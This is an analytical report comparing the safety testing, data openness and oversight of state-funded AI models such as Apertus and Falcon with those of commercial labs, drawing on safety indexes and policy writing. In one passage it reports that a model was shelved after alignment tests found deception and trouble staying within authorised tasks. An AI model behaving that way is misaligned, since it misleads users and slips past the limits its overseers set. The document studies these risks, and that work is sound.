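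Public money can bring its own profit motive. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, discuss Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that a public fund take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They object that the government would then profit from the companies' growth and have a reason to loosen regulation. They cite Norway's oil fund as a precedent, arguing that its stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that dependence on them has held back Norway's climate policy. They prefer public models that compete with private ones, so that companies have to match the public models' standards.

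By this argument, state ownership alone is not enough. Abu Dhabi's research council oversees both TII and AI71, which earns money from Falcon, so it has the mixed motives that Sanders and Schneier fear. Even Apertus falls short of their ideal, in which elections are central. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept that public bodies can become corrupt but reply that they "at least offer electoral means of public control". Voters have no such control over Falcon and only a distant influence on Apertus. Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus's scientists deliberately kept it independent of political institutions, and that citizens have less oversight of it than they would expect over a public water or electricity agency.

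Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, offer a reason that doesn't depend on elections. They think public AI should limit misuse mainly by governing how a model is built, rather than by monitoring how people use it. The Apertus team's work on its training data fits this approach. But Vincent, Bau and colleagues also warn that people will ignore a public model unless it is about as good as private ones. Public funding therefore does not remove competitive pressure, and the South Korean government has added to that pressure by paying teams to reach 95% of the leading models' performance.

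### Money, staff and lawsuits

Critics reply that public projects lack the money, specialists and fear of lawsuits that lead to safety work. Some advocates accept part of this. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) write that red teaming and monitoring need "sustained investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organizations cannot reliably provide". One co-author, Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, announced the open release of GPT-SW3.

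Tan and colleagues propose more public money with conditions attached. A government could, for example, require developers to give outside auditors access. None of the national programmes seems to have such a condition. Tan and colleagues cite a four-level scale of audits, which runs from limited outside testing, the usual practice today, to checks strict enough to support an international treaty. They answer the objection that public bodies are slow, prone to capture and unable to attract talent by pointing to GPS, the internet and the physics laboratory CERN. Those examples show that states can build difficult things, but they are weak evidence about how carefully a state would release a dangerous technology.

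The Apertus team was small. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that about 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 others contributed less time. The final training run used 6 million GPU hours and the whole project perhaps 10 million, which Sanders and Schneier value at $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates.

Computing costs still cannot explain every omission. A filter for hazardous biology like O'Brien and colleagues' would have added less than 60,000 GPU hours to the Apertus run, or at most $600,000 at the highest of those rates. Staff time was probably scarcer. Schlag also said that many of the tasks in maintaining a model for public use do not lead to publications or help an academic get tenure. Publishing a file of deletion requests every six months is one of those tasks, which may be one reason the promised output filter for Apertus 1.0 never appeared.

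Singapore is a better test of the budget explanation because the developer stayed the same while its methods changed. AI Singapore trained its earliest SEA-LION models from scratch on permissively licensed data. Although it remained publicly owned, it later switched to adapting models from Google and Alibaba, which do not disclose their training data. Sanders and Schneier attribute the change to the difficulty of balancing cost with usefulness.

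Lawsuits put pressure on companies. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and a jury reached a $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The national developers are less exposed because they publish weights and leave responsibility to users. This protection comes from not running a service, and a public body that ran one could lose it, as Vincent and colleagues point out. Lawsuits are also an imperfect safeguard, since these families sued only after someone had died.

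### What frontier developers do

In May 2024, 16 organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks. Four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released its review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks cover tests for severe risks, protection of model weights against theft, safeguards for released models and ways of holding the company to its rules. Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's first version from September 2023 and five versions since February 2026.

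The leading companies test whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as hacking computer systems or copying themselves without human help. To find out the most a model could do, they test versions trained without refusals and give them extra tools. The Apertus team removed its models' refusals for the same reason. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let outside groups test models before release and pay people who report faults. After release, OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, and Google DeepMind marks its models' output so that others can detect it.

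Companies have also withheld models from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks, in some cases for under $50 a run. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

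In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class. The US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, although later Fable models are publicly available. No government seems to have ordered the suspension of a state-funded model. The American government acted because of the model's capabilities, and governments have had no similar reason to act against the national models.

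Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

These decisions show that profit does not always push a company to release a model. Caution can also be good business, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them. The national developers have never faced the same choice with a model this capable, so we cannot tell from their record whether they would have been more careful.

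### How the companies score

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades in three of the areas.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
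| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Even the leading companies did poorly. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests.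 No company scored above D+ on its plans for controlling far more powerful AI.

The scores partly measure how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the institute's survey average 1.83, and the other four average 0.58. The institute also has its own interests. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, a cause the institute supports. The institute also helps fund the Public AI service that hosts Apertus.

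*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall probably comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

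Companies were most secretive about how they build their models. On average they met 27% of the indicators on data, computing and other inputs, compared with 46% on the model itself and 49% on its use after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most 3 of the 34 input indicators, and Mistral and Midjourney met none. IBM, a commercial company, met all 34 and scored 95 overall. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and auditors are likely to ask where the data came from. Customers, and not only funders, can therefore push a developer towards openness.

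### No grades for the national developers

Neither index grades any of the four national developers. The Future of Life Institute selects companies with the most capable models, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues leave out nonprofit and academic developers because their practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". A comparison with commercial labs would need to measure that difference.

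The closest thing to a public project with a transparency score is BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of the model that BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores the developers of BLOOMZ and nine commercial models by the share of disclosure indicators each met.

| Subject | BigScience (BLOOMZ) | Meta (Llama 2) | OpenAI (GPT-4) | Average of all ten |
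|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Labour behind the data | 86% | 29% | 14% | 17% |
| Computing | 14% | 57% | 14% | 17% |
| Risks | 0% | 57% | 57% | 24% |
| Measures against risks | 0% | 60% | 60% | 26% |

BigScience was the most open of the ten developers about its data but earned no credit in the index for disclosures about risks. This is one model from 2023, and the index covers only what developers published, so BigScience may have done more work on risks than its score reflects. EuroLLM fits the same pattern, since its team released much of its data but reported no safety tests for its 22B model. Apertus fits less well, because the Swiss team documented its data thoroughly and also described its tests of dangerous uses.

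### Apertus and OLMo

Public money is one of several possible causes of these differences. The developers also differ in how capable their models are, how much they can spend, whether they publish weights, which laws they follow and whether they work like a university. The fairest way to separate these causes is to compare developers that are alike in most of them.

The Allen Institute's OLMo is the closest private counterpart to Apertus. The teams behind both consist largely of researchers and release fully open models, but the institute has private backers. Sanders and Schneier note that it relies on Google and Nvidia for computing. The difference in funding will be smaller for future models, because in 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million.

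OLMo is not publicly owned, yet it is no less open about its data than Apertus, so public ownership is probably not the main cause of this openness. The aims of a research organisation explain the openness of both better than their funding does. The Apertus team does stand out on opt-outs. It removed older pages from sites that now refuse AI crawlers, and Sanders and Schneier knew of no other developer that had done so. Public funding may have encouraged this, but so may European law, which the team had in mind when it designed the filter.

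OLMo complied with fewer of HarmBench's harmful requests in English, while the small Apertus 1.5 was much safer when the requests came in other languages. This suggests that each team did best where it had concentrated its training. The Allen Institute also makes safety tools that other developers use. The Apertus team took refusal examples from the institute's CoCoNot dataset, and the institute has published a guardrail model called WildGuard.

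Apertus's public status may have helped it get outside testing. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory received version 1.5 before release, and a small private nonprofit might find such help harder to get. But state funding is not necessary for access to state experts, since the American government's testing centre also examines models from five large companies.

### Apertus and Falcon

Apertus and Falcon are both state-funded, yet their developers differ on nearly every practice except publishing weights. The Swiss team has a public charter, a detailed account of its data and specialist tests for dangerous uses, while TII has published no equivalent of any of these. TII is the only one of the four developers that signed the Seoul commitments, but according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it still had not published a framework in December 2025. State funding is therefore not enough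 to produce any of these practices.

G42, a second Abu Dhabi developer and the technology group behind the Jais models, had published a framework by then. Its chairman is a brother of the emirate's ruler, and the two organisations share a government and a legal system. Microsoft is an investor in G42, which may have needed to reassure American partners. In that case, its framework was a response to business pressure.

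The Swiss team has not published a full framework either. Its rule that a likely and severe risk can block a release is the closest equivalent among the four, but the rule has no measurable threshold. METR has written a template framework for developers whose systems are below the frontier, so the Swiss team could adopt one with little effort.

### National models and commercial open-weight models

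Gemma, Llama and Qwen are a good comparison for the national models because their makers also publish the weights. On HarmBench, the two groups' results overlap so much that ownership predicts little about whether a model refuses harmful requests. Company policy and model behaviour are worth examining separately. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment, yet its newest Qwen models are among the hardest open models to jailbreak. Chinese rules on what chatbots may produce are a plausible cause of that resistance.

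The companies differ more clearly from the national developers in how they test for severe misuse. When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said the model's improved science and mathematics had prompted the company to test whether it could help someone make harmful substances. Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model further on biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that the resulting model was still below the company's danger threshold. The Apertus team removed refusals from its models but did not describe training them further in dangerous skills.

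Experience with frontier models can improve a company's testing of its weaker models too. OpenAI and Google could draw on staff and methods they already had for their most powerful models, while a national developer that has never trained a frontier model would have to build that expertise from scratch or borrow it.

Comparing GPT-OSS with ChatGPT also separates the effect of open release from that of public funding. OpenAI can monitor how people use ChatGPT but not how they use downloaded copies of GPT-OSS, so private ownership would not let TII or the Swiss team monitor downloaded copies of their models either.

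### Small companies and frontier companies

Many smaller AI companies don't do much safety work, which suggests that private ownership doesn't produce it through lawsuits and larger budgets. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, and the other six companies average 0.75. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed on risk assessment because they gave the experts little or nothing to assess. The Apertus team, which has about 20 core researchers, has published more than that about its tests for dangerous uses.

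Like Apertus, Mistral is European and subject to the EU's rules for AI models. It has raised more than a billion euros. It also signed the EU's code of practice, which the Swiss institute had not. It still came last in the index, so neither money nor the law guarantees careful testing.

Building capable models does not guarantee good safety practices either. xAI builds large and powerful models but scored 0.65, and the experts criticised gaps in its testing and its lack of any procedure linking bad results to release decisions. Some small developers have done more than their size would suggest. Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, published a safety framework, as METR records. Capability gives a developer a reason to test for severe harm, but its leaders still have to decide to do so.

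### Which practices follow public money

The table sets out what the developers have disclosed. "None known" means that no public evidence of the practice has come to light.

| Developer | Main source of money | Publishes its training data | Applies opt-outs to older pages | Tests whether the model could help with severe harm | Can monitor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI (Apertus) | State | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
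| EuroLLM team | State | Much of it | None known | None known | No |
| TII (Falcon) | State | One large dataset | None known | None known | No |
| AI Sweden (GPT-SW3) | State and a private foundation | No | None known | None known | No |
| Allen Institute (OLMo) | Private donor and companies | Yes | None known | None known | No |
| Google (Gemma) | Company | No | None known | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT models) | Company | No | None known | Yes | Yes |
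| Mistral | Company | No | None known | Little disclosed | On its own service |

Data disclosure is the difference most clearly linked to public funding, especially when the money goes to universities. The teams behind Apertus, EuroLLM and Japan's university-led LLM-jp publish much more than Google, OpenAI or Mistral. The link is weaker for state laboratories such as TII, and the Allen Institute and IBM show that private money can have the same result.

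It is harder to tell why a developer would respect opt-outs, because only the Swiss team is known to have applied them to older pages. If one developer had been picked at random from the four national developers and the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the probability of picking a national one would be 4/13, or about 31%. The Swiss team's decision fits the theory that public developers are more careful about other people's rights, but a single case can't establish it.

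The amount of testing for severe misuse is more closely related to a model's capability than to who owns it. Companies with the strongest models test the most, most companies with weaker models test little, and three of the four national developers have reported no such tests. Apertus is the exception, and its academic team, its public role and its plan to build stronger versions may all have contributed. Six possible causes, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and four national projects can cover at most four of them.

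No case yet shows what a state-funded developer would do with a model that was dangerous to publish. South Korea may provide one if its contest or its cybersecurity project produces such a model and the companies have to decide whether to publish the weights.
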